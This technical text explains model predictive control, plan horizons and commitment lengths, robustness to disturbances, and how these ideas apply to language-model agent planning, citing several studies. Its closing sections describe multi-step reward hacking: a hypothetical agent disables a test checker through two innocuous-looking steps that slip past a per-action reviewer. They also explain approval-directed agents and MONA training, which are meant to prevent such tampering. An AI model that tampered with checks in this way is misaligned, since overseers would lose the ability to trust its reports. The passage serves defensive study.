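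Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, give a procedure that a program can follow, which falls back on the shifted old plan whenever the search finds nothing better. Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues go further for linear systems in *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*. They take the plan of any controller that needs little computation, even one that would not be stable on its own, and blend it with the shifted old plan in the best proportion. The result can't be worse than the shifted old plan, because the blend may consist entirely of that plan.

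The same procedure works as a rule for a reviewer who receives one plan after another:

1. Take the last accepted plan, remove the steps already carried out, and add as many steps of the known rule at the end.
2. Work out what this plan costs from the state the system is in now.
3. Accept the new plan if it breaks no constraint, ends in the terminal safe set and costs no more than that.
4. Close to the goal, also require that it costs no more than the terminal cost of the present state.
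5. If the new plan fails, carry on with the old one as extended in step 1.

Suppose the planner has N = 2 and a terminal cost of 5x², and the reviewer has accepted a plan that starts from 9. The plan applies −13 and then −7, which moves the state to 5 and then to 3. Its total cost is 369, compared with 344 for the best plan. The planner carries out the first step, which has a cost of 250, and arrives at 5.

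| Plan from 5 | Predicted states | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7, then −5 (the old plan and one step of the rule) | 3, 1 | 113 | the standard to meet |
| −8, then −4 | 2, 0 | 109 | accepted |
| −5, then −9 | 5, 1 | 161 | rejected |

The reviewer doesn't need to know that the best plan from 5 has a cost of 106. The rejected plan breaks no constraint and ends at 1, as the standard does, so a reviewer who checked only limits and final results would not object to it. But the plan leaves the state at 5 for the first step and puts the large action in the second, where the next replanning can postpone it again.

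Without step 4 of the rule, a system could leave a goal it had already reached. Suppose the state is 0, the goal, and the inherited plan applies 3 and then −5, passing through 3 and ending at 1, at a cost of 48. Another plan that left 0 and had a cost of 48 would be no worse than the inherited one. But the terminal cost at 0 is 0, so step 4 allows only a plan that stays there.

The rule requires the reviewer to keep the last plan, since the present state no longer determines the value. Two systems in the same state can face different standards, depending on what the reviewer accepted before. The cost function and the terminal cost must also stay the same from one review to the next, because a planner that could change them could make any plan look like an improvement.

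### When the smallest error is too much

So far the system has always moved as the plan predicted. Suppose instead that an unforeseen push of up to 1 in either direction hits the system x+ = 2x + u at every step. The one-step controller with a terminal cost of 5x² still cuts the state to a third each time, and the push then adds at most 1. The state can't settle at 0, but it ends up within 1.5 of it, or within 0.75 if the pushes are half as large. When disturbances never stop, no controller can guarantee more than this kind of bound, which shrinks with the disturbances, and it seems reasonable to expect one from every stable controller.

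It would be wrong to expect it. Rawlings and colleagues give an example that they take from a 2004 paper by the control theorist Andrew Teel. The state has two parts, x1 and x2, and |x| is its distance from the target (0, 0):

```
x1+ = (1 − u) · x1
x2+ = u · |x|            with u between −1 and 1
```

The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end exactly at the target, (0, 0). Applying 1 sets x1 to zero but sets x2 to the magnitude of the whole state. Applying 0 sets x2 to zero and leaves x1 unchanged. Unless x1 is zero, the only admissible plan is therefore to apply 1 and then 0. From (1, 1), this plan leads to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0). The controller reaches the target from every starting state in at most two steps.

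Now let a disturbance add 0.01 to both parts at every step. After the first step the state is (0.01, 1.42). Since x1 isn't zero, the controller has to clear it first, so it applies 1 again. That moves everything into x2, and the disturbance brings x1 back to 0.01. At every step the controller plans to clear x2 next, but it never does. After 100 steps x2 is above 2.4, and it grows without limit. A disturbance a thousand times smaller has the same effect, only more slowly.

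*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that this can happen when the planning problem has state constraints, or when it combines a terminal constraint with a short horizon. A controller can then lose stability under tiny disturbances while remaining recursively feasible, even though the system stays well inside the region where admissible plans exist. The usual reference for the problem is *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004). According to Allan and colleagues, that paper also showed that linear systems with quadratic costs and linear constraints are not affected.

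### When ordinary controllers tolerate small errors

The difference comes from the value function, which gives the total cost of the best plan from each state. With a stage cost of x1² + x2² + u² in Teel's example, the value at (0, 1) is 1, because applying no control reaches the target in one step. At (0.01, 1) it is about 3. An error of 0.01 therefore raises the value by about 2, which is more than one step lowers it. In the doubling system, a small error changes the value only slightly, so the drop in value at each step outweighs the error when the state is far enough from the target.

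Rawlings and colleagues report a theorem that a system that settles at its target does so robustly if and only if it has a continuous Lyapunov function, one without jumps. For linear systems with linear constraints, the value function is known to be continuous, so ordinary controllers for them tolerate small errors.

A jump in the action is less serious than a jump in the value. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a tiny change in its position can switch the best choice from one to the other. At the switching point both plans are equally good, so the value doesn't jump. Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that receding-horizon control frequently produces discontinuous feedback, so a theorem that required continuous feedback would exclude many controllers.

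Allan and colleagues prove that, under conditions engineers can arrange, small errors do no great harm even when the value isn't continuous. They assume that the model and the costs are continuous, and that only the limits on the actions are hard, with a penalty replacing each limit on the state. They also assume that the terminal set consists of the states whose terminal cost is below some level. The known rule then moves any state on the edge of this set into its interior, which leaves room for an error. Teel's example has no such room because its terminal set is a single point, so any deviation misses it. The result covers errors in measuring the state as well as disturbances, and it also applies to controllers that follow the procedure for good-enough plans.

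The tolerated error can be small when a plan ends at the edge of the allowed region. Suppose the doubling system's plans must end within 3 of the target. If a plan ended at 3, the rule brings it to 1, which leaves a margin of 2. An error made now doubles with each step of the old plan. With N = 3 it is eight times as large at the end, so the shifted plan is sure to stay admissible only if the error is at most 0.25. With N = 5 the limit is about 0.06. The controller may well find another plan after a larger error, but the proof no longer guarantees one.

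*Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) examines a harder case, in which the same action changes one part of the state by u and the other by u³. The controller has three steps to reach zero exactly. From (3, 3) it can apply −1 three times, at a total cost of 31. If the second part is slightly smaller than 3, no similar plan reaches zero, and the best remaining plan costs over 600. Such jumps in cost occur arbitrarily close to the target, but the controller still tolerates small errors because one step always takes the state into a region that the jumps don't touch. The gap between that region and the jumps narrows near the target, but the jumps there are small too.

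These results prove that errors below some positive size are harmless, but they don't give that size. *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright) allows errors that are "sufficiently small but otherwise arbitrary", and needs an extra continuity assumption when the state has hard limits. An engineer who knows that the wind can push a drone by up to half a metre can't tell from such a theorem whether that is small enough.

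### Planning inside tighter limits

In tube control, the engineer first states how large the errors can be, and the controller then leaves room for all of them. The name comes from picturing the planned path as the centre line of a tube that contains every path the errors could cause.

Rawlings and colleagues illustrate it with a system that has an error w of up to 1 in either direction at each step:

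```
x+ = x + u + w
```

If the controller carries out a plan without correcting for errors, the errors add up, and after ten steps the state can be 10 away from the plan. So the controller subtracts half the current deviation from each planned action. The deviation then halves at each step before the next error is added, and it never exceeds 2.

If the real limit is x ≤ 10, the controller plans as if it were 8. It also plans with an action limit of 4 instead of 5, to leave room for a correction as large as 1. Any plan within these tighter limits keeps the real system within the real limits, whatever sequence of permitted errors occurs. The engineer works out the tighter limits once in advance, so each replanning takes about as much computation as it would without errors.

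Considering the errors one sequence at a time would be far slower, since even two possible errors per step over 20 steps produce more than a million sequences. Min-max control, which plans against the worst sequence, can also provide a guarantee, but Allan and colleagues cite findings that it takes a lot of computation and often performs poorly.

A tube reduces the range that plans can use. One of the textbook's examples has two state variables and an action, all limited to 1, and errors of at most 0.1. Over time, the errors can move the first variable about 0.55 from the plan, so plans must limit it to about 0.45. Somewhat larger errors would leave no room for any plan. The controller can recover some of this range by using smaller margins for the early steps, when few errors have accumulated. In the example with the limit of 10, the planning limits for the first three steps would be 9,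 8.5 and 8.25.

Tightening the constraints can make up for a poor calculation as well as a poor model. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) describes a controller whose optimizer stops early and may return a plan that slightly violates the constraints. The controller estimates how large the violation can be and tightens the constraints by that amount, so the plan it carries out satisfies the original ones.

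Tube control also brings the system only near its target. The planned path reaches the target, and the real state ends up within the tube around that path, so within 2 of the target in the first example. The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the stated bound. Rawlings and colleagues warn that such a controller may fail if a disturbance exceeds that bound, and that it may need separate ways to detect faults and recover from them. Stochastic versions require only that the system stay within its limits with a chosen probability, but designing them requires knowing how likely the errors are.

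### Judging a new plan after an error

Errors also affect the reviewer's rule. In the earlier example, the planner expected to be at 5 after its first step, and the plan to beat had a cost of 113. If a push leaves the system at 6 instead, the best possible plan has a cost of 153, so a reviewer who still required the planner to beat 113 would reject every new plan. The rule therefore calculates the old plan's cost from the system's current state.

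Comparing a new plan with the old actions unchanged sets the standard too low instead. Applying −7 and −5 from 6 takes the state to 5 and then 5 again, at a cost of 260, which almost any new plan would beat. The tube's method gives a fairer standard. If the old plan includes a correction of −5/3 times the deviation, its actions become −8.67 and −5.56, the state goes to 3.33 and then 1.11, and the cost is 159. To beat that, a new plan has to be nearly as good as the best one.

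The comparison also helps the reviewer find out why the cost of finishing has risen. If the system is where the old plan predicted, the new plan caused the rise. If the system is somewhere else, part of the rise comes from the disturbance, and the corrected old plan shows how much.

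## How far ahead should a plan look, and how much of it should be carried out?

A plan should look far enough ahead to include the benefits of early effort, and the executor should replan well before reaching the plan's end. How much of the plan the executor can safely carry out before replanning depends on how quickly predictions become inaccurate and how much effort replanning takes.

The optimization horizon N and the commitment length m are separate choices, and both are distinct from the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, uses "horizon" for the number of steps a task requires. A controller can work through a fifty-step task with N = 5 and m = 1.

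### One system, seven settings

The doubling system from the stability proof (x+ = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step and no terminal cost) shows the separate effects of how far a plan looks ahead and how much of it is carried out. From 10, the best three-step plan applies −15, −5 and 0, which takes the state to 5, 5 and 10. The best four-step plan applies −16, −6, −2 and 0, which takes it to 4, 2, 2 and 4. The table gives the total cost of bringing the state from 10 to zero when the controller carries out the first m actions of each plan. The lowest possible total is about 424.

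| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3 | 433 | 500 | never arrives | |
| N = 4 | 424 | 425 | 433 | 500 |

Looking one step further ahead lowers the cost at every commitment length. Carrying out more of each plan barely raises the cost at first, but raises it a lot as the commitment nears the full length of the plan. The last action of every plan is to do nothing, because any benefit from acting would come after the horizon. With N = 3 and m = 3, the controller carries out that idle step too, and the state is back at 10 each time it replans. A controller that always discards the last part of its plan avoids these idle steps.

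### A guarantee for plans without a terminal cost

When an engineer can't calculate a terminal cost, a formula derived in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2010) gives the values of N and m that are safe for a whole class of systems.

They assume that the system is reasonably easy to control. From every state, some sequence of actions must keep the stage cost after n steps to at most C × σⁿ times the smallest stage cost possible at the start. The overshoot C, which is at least 1, allows for the extra effort of getting the system moving, and the decay rate σ lies between 0 and 1. With C = 2, σ = 0.5 and a smallest starting cost of 8, the costs of successive steps may be at most 16, 8, 4, 2, and so on. These bounds limit the total cost of the best plan, but the controller doesn't have to follow the actions that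 satisfy them.

With a suitable terminal cost, the value (the cost of the best plan) falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. Without one, it may fall by less, and α is the share of the cost by which it is certain to fall:

```
value before a segment − value after it  ≥  α × cost of the segment
```

If α is positive and the stage cost measures the distance from the target, the system converges to the target. Summing the inequality over all segments shows that α times the total cost is at most the cost of the first plan. The first plan covers only N steps, so its cost is no more than the lowest possible cost over an infinite horizon. The total cost is therefore at most 1/α times that minimum. With α = 0.5 it can be up to twice the minimum, and with α = 1 it equals the minimum.

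If the last step of the plan has no extra weight, their formula for α simplifies to this:

```
γ(k) = C × (1 − σ^k) / (1 − σ)         limit on the cost of k steps,

per unit of starting cost
g(k) = γ(k) / (γ(k) − 1)
G(j) = g(N) × g(N−1) × ...             the last j factors

α = 1 − 1 / ( (G(m) − 1) × (G(N−m) − 1) )
```

For C = 2 and σ = 0.5, γ(2) to γ(5) are 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875, and g(2) to g(5) are 1.5, 1.4, 1.364 and 1.348. With N = 5 and m = 1, G(1) is 1.348 and G(4) is 3.860. The product in the formula is 0.348 × 2.860, or 0.995, so α is about −0.005. With m = 2, G(2) is 1.838 and G(3) is 2.573. The product is then 1.318, so α is about 0.24.

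| N | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = N/2, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.48 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

With N = 5, a controller that replans after every step has no guarantee, but one that replans after every second step does. With N = 6, the total cost is guaranteed to be at most 3.4 times the optimum for m = 1 and 1.9 times for m = 3. As N grows, α approaches 1 for any fixed m.

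Grüne and colleagues cite an earlier result that when α is negative and m = 1, at least one system meeting the assumption will fail to settle at its target. They conjecture that the same is true for longer segments.

But the formula has to cover the worst system in the class, so it can be very cautious about any particular one. In the doubling system, a rule that halves the state at each step has a cost of 3.25x² at the first step and a quarter of the previous step's cost at each later one, so C is 3.25 and σ is 0.25. The formula then requires N = 7 with m = 1, or N = 6 with m = 3. The table of costs above shows that N = 3 is already enough with m = 1. The actual cost also rises with m, while the guarantee improves as m increases up to half of N.

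### Why a longer segment can strengthen the guarantee

At the end of a segment, the controller could follow the rest of its old plan for a while and then switch to the sequence that the assumption guarantees. The best new plan costs no more than this combination. With C = 2 and σ = 0.5, the new sequence can cost nearly four times the stage cost at the point where it starts, so the proof uses a switching point in the old plan where the stage cost is low.

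A longer segment spreads the penalty for one switch over more completed steps, but it leaves less of the old plan in which to find a low-cost point. The two effects balance exactly, so α is the same for m and N − m. In the case worked out here, α is highest when the controller carries out half the plan.

Carrying out more of each plan before replanning can therefore make up for a shorter horizon. Suppose a system can always reach its target in one step, at up to γ = 20 times the smallest starting cost. According to the formula, a controller that replans after every step needs a horizon of N = 60 for a guarantee, while one that carries out half of each plan needs only N = 28. The first requirement grows roughly as γ × ln γ, and the second as about 1.4 × γ. A shorter horizon makes each optimization easier to solve, and carrying out more of the plan doesn't make it harder.

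The advantage depends on how the costs decay. In one example from Grüne and colleagues, the costs of the first three steps may be 1.24, 1.14 and 1.04 times the smallest starting cost, and later costs are zero. With N = 4, the formula gives 0.01 for m = 1 and −0.006 for m = 2, so the guarantee holds for the shorter segment but not the longer one. For costs that decay at a constant rate, as in the table, they prove that if the guarantee holds for m = 1, it holds for every m up to N − 1, even if the length changes from one segment to the next.

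They needed that last result for controllers that send commands over an unreliable network. Each message contains a whole sequence of actions, and the machine works through the sequence until the next message arrives after an unpredictable delay. An executor waiting for approvals that arrive at irregular times is in a similar position, except that it may not have permission to carry out the rest of the sequence.

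Putting extra weight on the last step of the plan, as a crude terminal cost, also helps in most cases. With C = 2 and σ = 0.5, counting the last step six times raises α to 1 for m = 2. But in one of the paper's examples, too much weight removes a guarantee unless the controller uses longer segments.

The paper's simulation results are less uniform than its theory. For a pendulum on a cart with N = 70, the estimated α was negative when the controller replanned after one to four steps and positive with longer segments. For a model of a rotating arm on a platform with N = 13, longer segments hardly improved the estimate, and the actual cost rose with m.

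### When something disturbs the plan

All these results assume a perfect model, so carrying out a long segment before replanning does little harm. *Robustness of Performance and Stability for Multistep and Updated Multistep MPC Schemes* (Grüne and Palma, 2015) studies the effect of disturbances. A controller can't react to them in the middle of a long segment, so it is considerably less robust than one that replans at every step.

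Their remedy is to optimize again at every step, but only over what remains of the current plan. If the plan had four steps, the controller solves a three-step problem after the first step and a two-step problem after the second. It returns to a full four-step plan at the end of the segment. The shorter problems are faster to solve than the full one, and the previous solution is a good starting point if the disturbance was small. If there was no disturbance, the update changes nothing, because the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the remaining steps.

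Suppose the doubling system starts at 10 with N = 4 and m = 3, and an unforeseen push adds 1 during the first step.

| State after | Plan | Old plan carried out blindly | Remainder optimized again | Full new plan each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

When the plan is carried out blindly, the error doubles at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4. Reoptimizing the remaining steps holds the error at 0.5. Making a full new plan does better still because it doesn't keep the old horizon and its weak last steps.

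Grüne and Palma prove that updating in this way gives better guarantees of stability and performance than carrying out the segment without updates. Another method needs even less computation because it skips the optimization and estimates how the best actions shift with the measured error. In their numerical example, it behaved almost identically to re-optimizing.

The same idea works for organizations. The town council's contractor could revise the remaining weeks of a three-month wave every Monday while keeping its end date and budget fixed. This would correct for a sick programmer or a late delivery, but not for a wave with the wrong goal.

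### The price of a new plan

A simple model shows how the two costs of m trade off. Suppose a new plan costs K, and a step carried out k steps after the last look costs d × k more than it would with an up-to-date plan. The average extra cost per step is then

```
K/m + d × (m − 1)/2,     which is lowest near  m = √(2K/d).
```

With K = 8 and d = 1, the best segment has four steps and an average overhead of 3.5, compared with 8 for segments of either one or sixteen steps. If K quadruples, the best segment only doubles in length. This also holds when K includes the time a person spends approving each plan. The model assumes that the penalty grows by a fixed amount with each blind step, but errors in the doubling system grow exponentially, which favours much shorter segments.

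Robots that learn from human demonstrations often work in segments too, a practice called action chunking. A neural network takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions and predicts a chunk, which is a short sequence of N movements. The robot carries out several of them (m) before it uses a new image.

One reason to carry out several movements from each prediction is the time the network needs. If a robot makes 50 movements per second and the network takes a tenth of a second, the robot makes five movements during each calculation, so it can't use a fresh prediction for every movement. Predictions from successive images may also alternate between two equally good ways of reaching for an object, and using each prediction for several movements reduces this switching.

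The drawback is a delayed reaction. A robot that carries out 25 movements at this rate ignores new images for half a second, while a cup sliding at 10 centimetres per second moves 5 centimetres. With chunks of five movements, the robot replans every tenth of a second, but the image is already a tenth of a second old when the chunk starts. By the last movement, the cup is about 2 centimetres from where the image showed it. Shortening the chunk further wouldn't help much unless the network became faster or learned to predict the cup's motion.

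In real-time chunking, the network calculates the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and the new chunk has to continue from the movements the robot makes in the meantime. This avoids a pause or a jerk between chunks, but the new chunk is still based on an image taken before those movements.

### Agents that guess the rest of the map

For a language-model agent, K is mainly the price and delay of another call to the model. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents call the model and how often they fail under two styles of commitment in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, carries out that segment, and then extends the plan. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

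In their main test, Coin Collector, an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a building with nine rooms, without knowing which rooms connect. The test has 100 problems, whose shortest routes take two to six moves. In some runs the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of the buildings. The researchers used three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives averages over the three for agents that write their plans directly.

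| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after some failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

All of these agents solved at least 99 percent of the problems. They had nine to twelve attempts, depending on the building, and rejected actions did no harm, so the styles differ in efficiency but hardly at all in success rate.

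With the statistics, the aggressive agents made about 1.8 fewer calls per problem than the conservative ones but had about 1.5 more failures. Full commitment is therefore worthwhile if a failure is less bad than making about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, it saved only 0.6 calls and caused 2.8 more failures, so a failure would have to be less bad than about a fifth of an extra call. A wrong click on a website the agent knows may do that little harm. But a wrong step in a laboratory protocol can destroy the sample, and Huang and colleagues recommend conservative commitment there.

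From the shortest routes to the longest, the conservative agents' calls rose from 3.1 to 6.6, while the failures of aggressive agents without statistics rose from 1.9 to 4.2.

Search programs with no language model show the same effect in the number of actions they need. A program that always went to the nearest unvisited room it knew of needed about 7 actions per problem. One that invented a complete map, planned through it and corrected it after each rejection needed about 14. A program with the true map needed 4.

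The researchers also gave the agents household tasks with hidden objects and rooms, in a simplified version of the benchmark ALFWorld, where the models had to rely on common sense, such as where people usually keep plates. Agents that wrote their plans directly had similar results. With Qwen3.8-27B, the aggressive and conservative agents both solved every problem, but the aggressive one made 3.7 calls and failed 2.7 times per problem, while the conservative one made 5.9 calls and failed 0.14 times.

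Huang and colleagues also tested agents in which the model only describes the problem in a formal language and a separate program works out the plan. These agents were much less reliable in the household tasks, solving between 26 and 75 percent of the problems. Errors in the formal descriptions make it hard to isolate the effect of commitment in these results. In Coin Collector, for example, DeepSeek-Flash often failed because it had not updated the agent's location.

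Aggressive agents of this kind also took the statistics too literally, writing likely connections into their descriptions almost as if they were facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes reinstated a likely connection after seeing that it didn't exist. The statistics were perfectly accurate because they came from the same 100 problems used in the test. Full commitment would probably do worse with outdated or wrong statistics, but the researchers didn't test this.

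The comparison also mixes three differences, because the aggressive agents looked further ahead, carried out more of each plan and, in some runs, had information that the conservative agents never received. Testing an agent that used the statistics to plan to the goal but replanned after each room would separate the effect of N from that of m. Such an agent might need about as many calls as the conservative agent, but it could choose better rooms to explore.

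### Three steps ahead, one step at a time

FLARE, an agent method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, comes much closer to receding-horizon control. By default it looks three steps ahead and carries out one, so N = 3 and m = 1:

1. The language model proposes a limited number of possible actions.
2. The program simulates paths that start with these actions.
3. The model compares the paths and scores them by where they lead.
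4. The program credits each score to every action along the path, so a bad ending lowers the rating of the first step.
5. The agent carries out the first action with the best rating and starts again.

In the main tests, an agent answered questions by moving through a graph of linked facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The tests compared FLARE with three simpler strategies. The single-step agent takes whichever action looks best now. Beam search keeps several partial paths but ranks them by how good each step looks. The lookahead agent simulates a few steps without FLARE's full search. Each strategy was tested with four models, from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA to GPT-4o, in two existing agent designs.

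| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First step into a trap | Recovery after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The middle columns give average accuracy in percent on three sets of questions. A trap is an action that scores well immediately but leads to a poor part of the graph. Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step agent. All the strategies performed about equally well when forced to start with a correct action, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. Most of the benefit of looking ahead therefore came from the first decision.

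These tests mainly show the effect of N and of better scoring. The closest comparison of commitment lengths comes from ALFWorld, where an agent that searched ahead in a similar way but carried out its whole plan succeeded in 73.5 percent of tasks, compared with 77.8 percent for FLARE. Part of this 4.3-point gap may come from other features of FLARE, such as limiting the candidate actions and reusing the scores of similar paths. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting also carried out full plans and reached 77.4 percent, so training may be able to make up for much of what replanning provides, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

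FLARE uses a lot of computation per step. In an efficiency test it used about 21,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and without its limit on candidate actions it needed about 61,000 for similar accuracy. The remaining errors were mostly of a different kind, such as going in circles or stopping before the answer. The extra computation can still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that FLARE's accuracy kept rising with the token budget, while the accuracy of the other strategies soon levelled off.

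### Why the agent results differ

Wang and colleagues found that careful planning with short commitment clearly improved accuracy, while Huang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between short and long commitment. Much of this discrepancy is due to the different tasks they used.

In the graph questions, FLARE could simulate the result of each action, and the graph always contained a path to the answer, but the agent lacked a reliable way to judge which paths were good. Looking further ahead improved that judgement, and replanning after each step kept one misjudged path from determining all the later steps. The single-step agent recovered from only about one in twenty errors.

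In Coin Collector, the agent knew its goal but not the map. Simulating further ahead only adds guesses unless the agent has good statistics, while a single move reveals real connections. A wrong guess led to one rejected action, and the agent could then try again from the same place. With so many attempts available, nearly every strategy eventually succeeds, so a benchmark that reports only success would not show how the strategies differ.

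The software around the model also matters. Chen and colleagues call it the harness, which includes the control loop, memory and error-recovery rules. They report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. In most of these agents, the harness includes the commitment length, the number of attempts and the record of what went wrong. If a study changes several of these at once, we can't attribute the result to m. Seven settings of N and m were enough to show their separate effects in the doubling system, and the same grid would be feasible for an agent in a simulated building.

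### Checking more often than planning

The definition of m combines how often the executor observes and how often it plans. These intervals can differ, and making a new plan usually takes more effort than observing.

The aggressive agents in Coin Collector didn't always use what they observed. Their plans named the room that each move should reach. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, a move led to a different room, but the agent continued with the old plan because the environment hadn't rejected an action. In 805 of those 809 rounds, the environment rejected a later action in the same plan.

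A short program could have compared each new room with the plan and called the model at the first mismatch. This would have interrupted only four rounds that went on to finish without a rejection, and it would have prevented the useless moves in the others. Such a check needs a plan that states what the executor should see after each step, not just a list of actions. It is also harder when small differences are normal. A drone is never exactly where its plan predicted, so someone has to decide how large a deviation justifies a new plan.

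## Does carrying out one step at a time make an agent short-sighted?

Carrying out one step at a time does not make an agent short-sighted. A chess program commits to one move at a time and still aims at checkmate many moves later. Committing to one step limits how much an agent can do before someone checks again. The outcomes it works towards depend on how far ahead it compares them, and on any terminal cost or learned estimate that accounts for what happens after that point.

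The argument has four steps:

1. A smaller m limits the harm an agent can do before the next look.
2. The agent chooses its actions as the start of an N-step plan and judges the plan as a whole. A result that arrives only at step N therefore counts in the choice of step 1.
3. At the next replanning, if the cost function is the same and nobody has stopped the agent, a distant outcome that was worth pursuing before is usually still worth pursuing, and it is now closer.
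4. So a smaller m gives a reviewer more chances to intervene, but the distant outcome still influences every action the agent proposes.

A small horizon N doesn't necessarily make a controller short-sighted either. In the doubling system, a controller that planned one step ahead with the right terminal cost did as well as one with an infinite horizon.

Trained agents may have no explicit plan whose length can be measured. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, up to the end of the task. A neural network trained this way can pick one action at a time, without simulating future steps, and still take the rest of the task into account. How far ahead its choices look depends on the horizon its developers used in training.

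### A harmless first step

Suppose a software agent has to convert a company's tables to a new format. A checking program counts the tables that pass, and the agent's score is that count. A person reviews every action, so m is 1. The agent can work in three ways:

- It can convert tables by hand, and two pass per step.
- It can spend two steps writing a conversion script, after which four tables pass per step.
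- It can move the checker's settings into a temporary folder and then empty the folder. Without its settings the checker passes everything, so the agent can submit five unconverted tables per step.

| N | By hand | Script | Disabled checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

With N = 4 or more, the agent starts by moving a settings file. The reviewer sees a small, reversible change and approves it. Then the agent proposes to empty a temporary folder, which is also routine. A reviewer who remembers that the settings file was moved to that folder would stop it, but one who judges each action separately has no reason to.

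Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. It is multi-step if it requires at least two actions in combination.

With N = 3, the agent has no incentive to disable the checker, because that scores 5 and converting by hand scores 6. But it also stops writing the script, because a shorter horizon removes good plans as well as bad ones if their rewards come late. No horizon in the table produces the script without the tampering, since both take two steps to set up and tampering scores higher.

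The protection also depends on where the agent starts. If a colleague has already moved the settings for some other reason, an agent with N = 3 can score 10 by emptying the folder, compared with 6 by hand. Even with N = 2, it would score 5 by emptying the folder and 4 by hand. Only an agent with N = 1 would go on converting tables. Farquhar and colleagues make this point more generally: an agent that looks M steps ahead can reach the set-up for a longer hack by chance and then need fewer than M steps to exploit it. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward. In one of their examples, looking two steps ahead instead of one changes the agent's total reward from 91 to −91.

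### Agents that aim at approval

An agent can still choose to write the script without a longer horizon if someone else supplies the foresight. Suppose the agent looks only one step ahead, but the reviewer rates each proposed action and adds 3 points if she can see that it will save work later. Each of the two steps of writing the script now scores 3, converting by hand scores 2, and moving the checker's settings scores 0 because she sees no use in it. The agent therefore writes the script.

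Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed agents of this kind in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. The weaker of the two therefore limits Arthur's decisions, because a move has to look good to both.

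Christiano gives several reasons why the arrangement could still be useful. Arthur only has to predict the ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment, and can rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. Mistakes should also do less harm, because careless ratings from Hugh lead to careless work from Arthur, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem.

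How much risk Arthur takes depends on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so he drives. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate actions by what Arthur knew when he chose, and penalize a wrong crossing much more than excessive caution. The same applies to a person who approves segments of a plan, since praising gambles that happened to succeed teaches the executor to gamble.

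In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines an agent that picks the action the operator would consider best "upon reflection", and adds that a formal version needs definitions of both the operator and reflection. He was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing somewhere inside it.

### MONA: training with a short horizon

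MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It turns Christiano's idea into a training method by changing what each action gets credit for:

```
ordinary training:   reward now + expected rewards of all later steps
MONA:                reward now + approval now
```

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as long as she likes, or ask the agent to explain itself, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

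Farquhar and colleagues prove that training an agent this way gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive. In the example, it would have no reason to prepare the reviewer for next week's request, but it would have a reason to describe the settings change as useful.

The experiments tested the method in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per task. In the third, a simpler program moved boxes on a small grid.

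| Environment | Task | How to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
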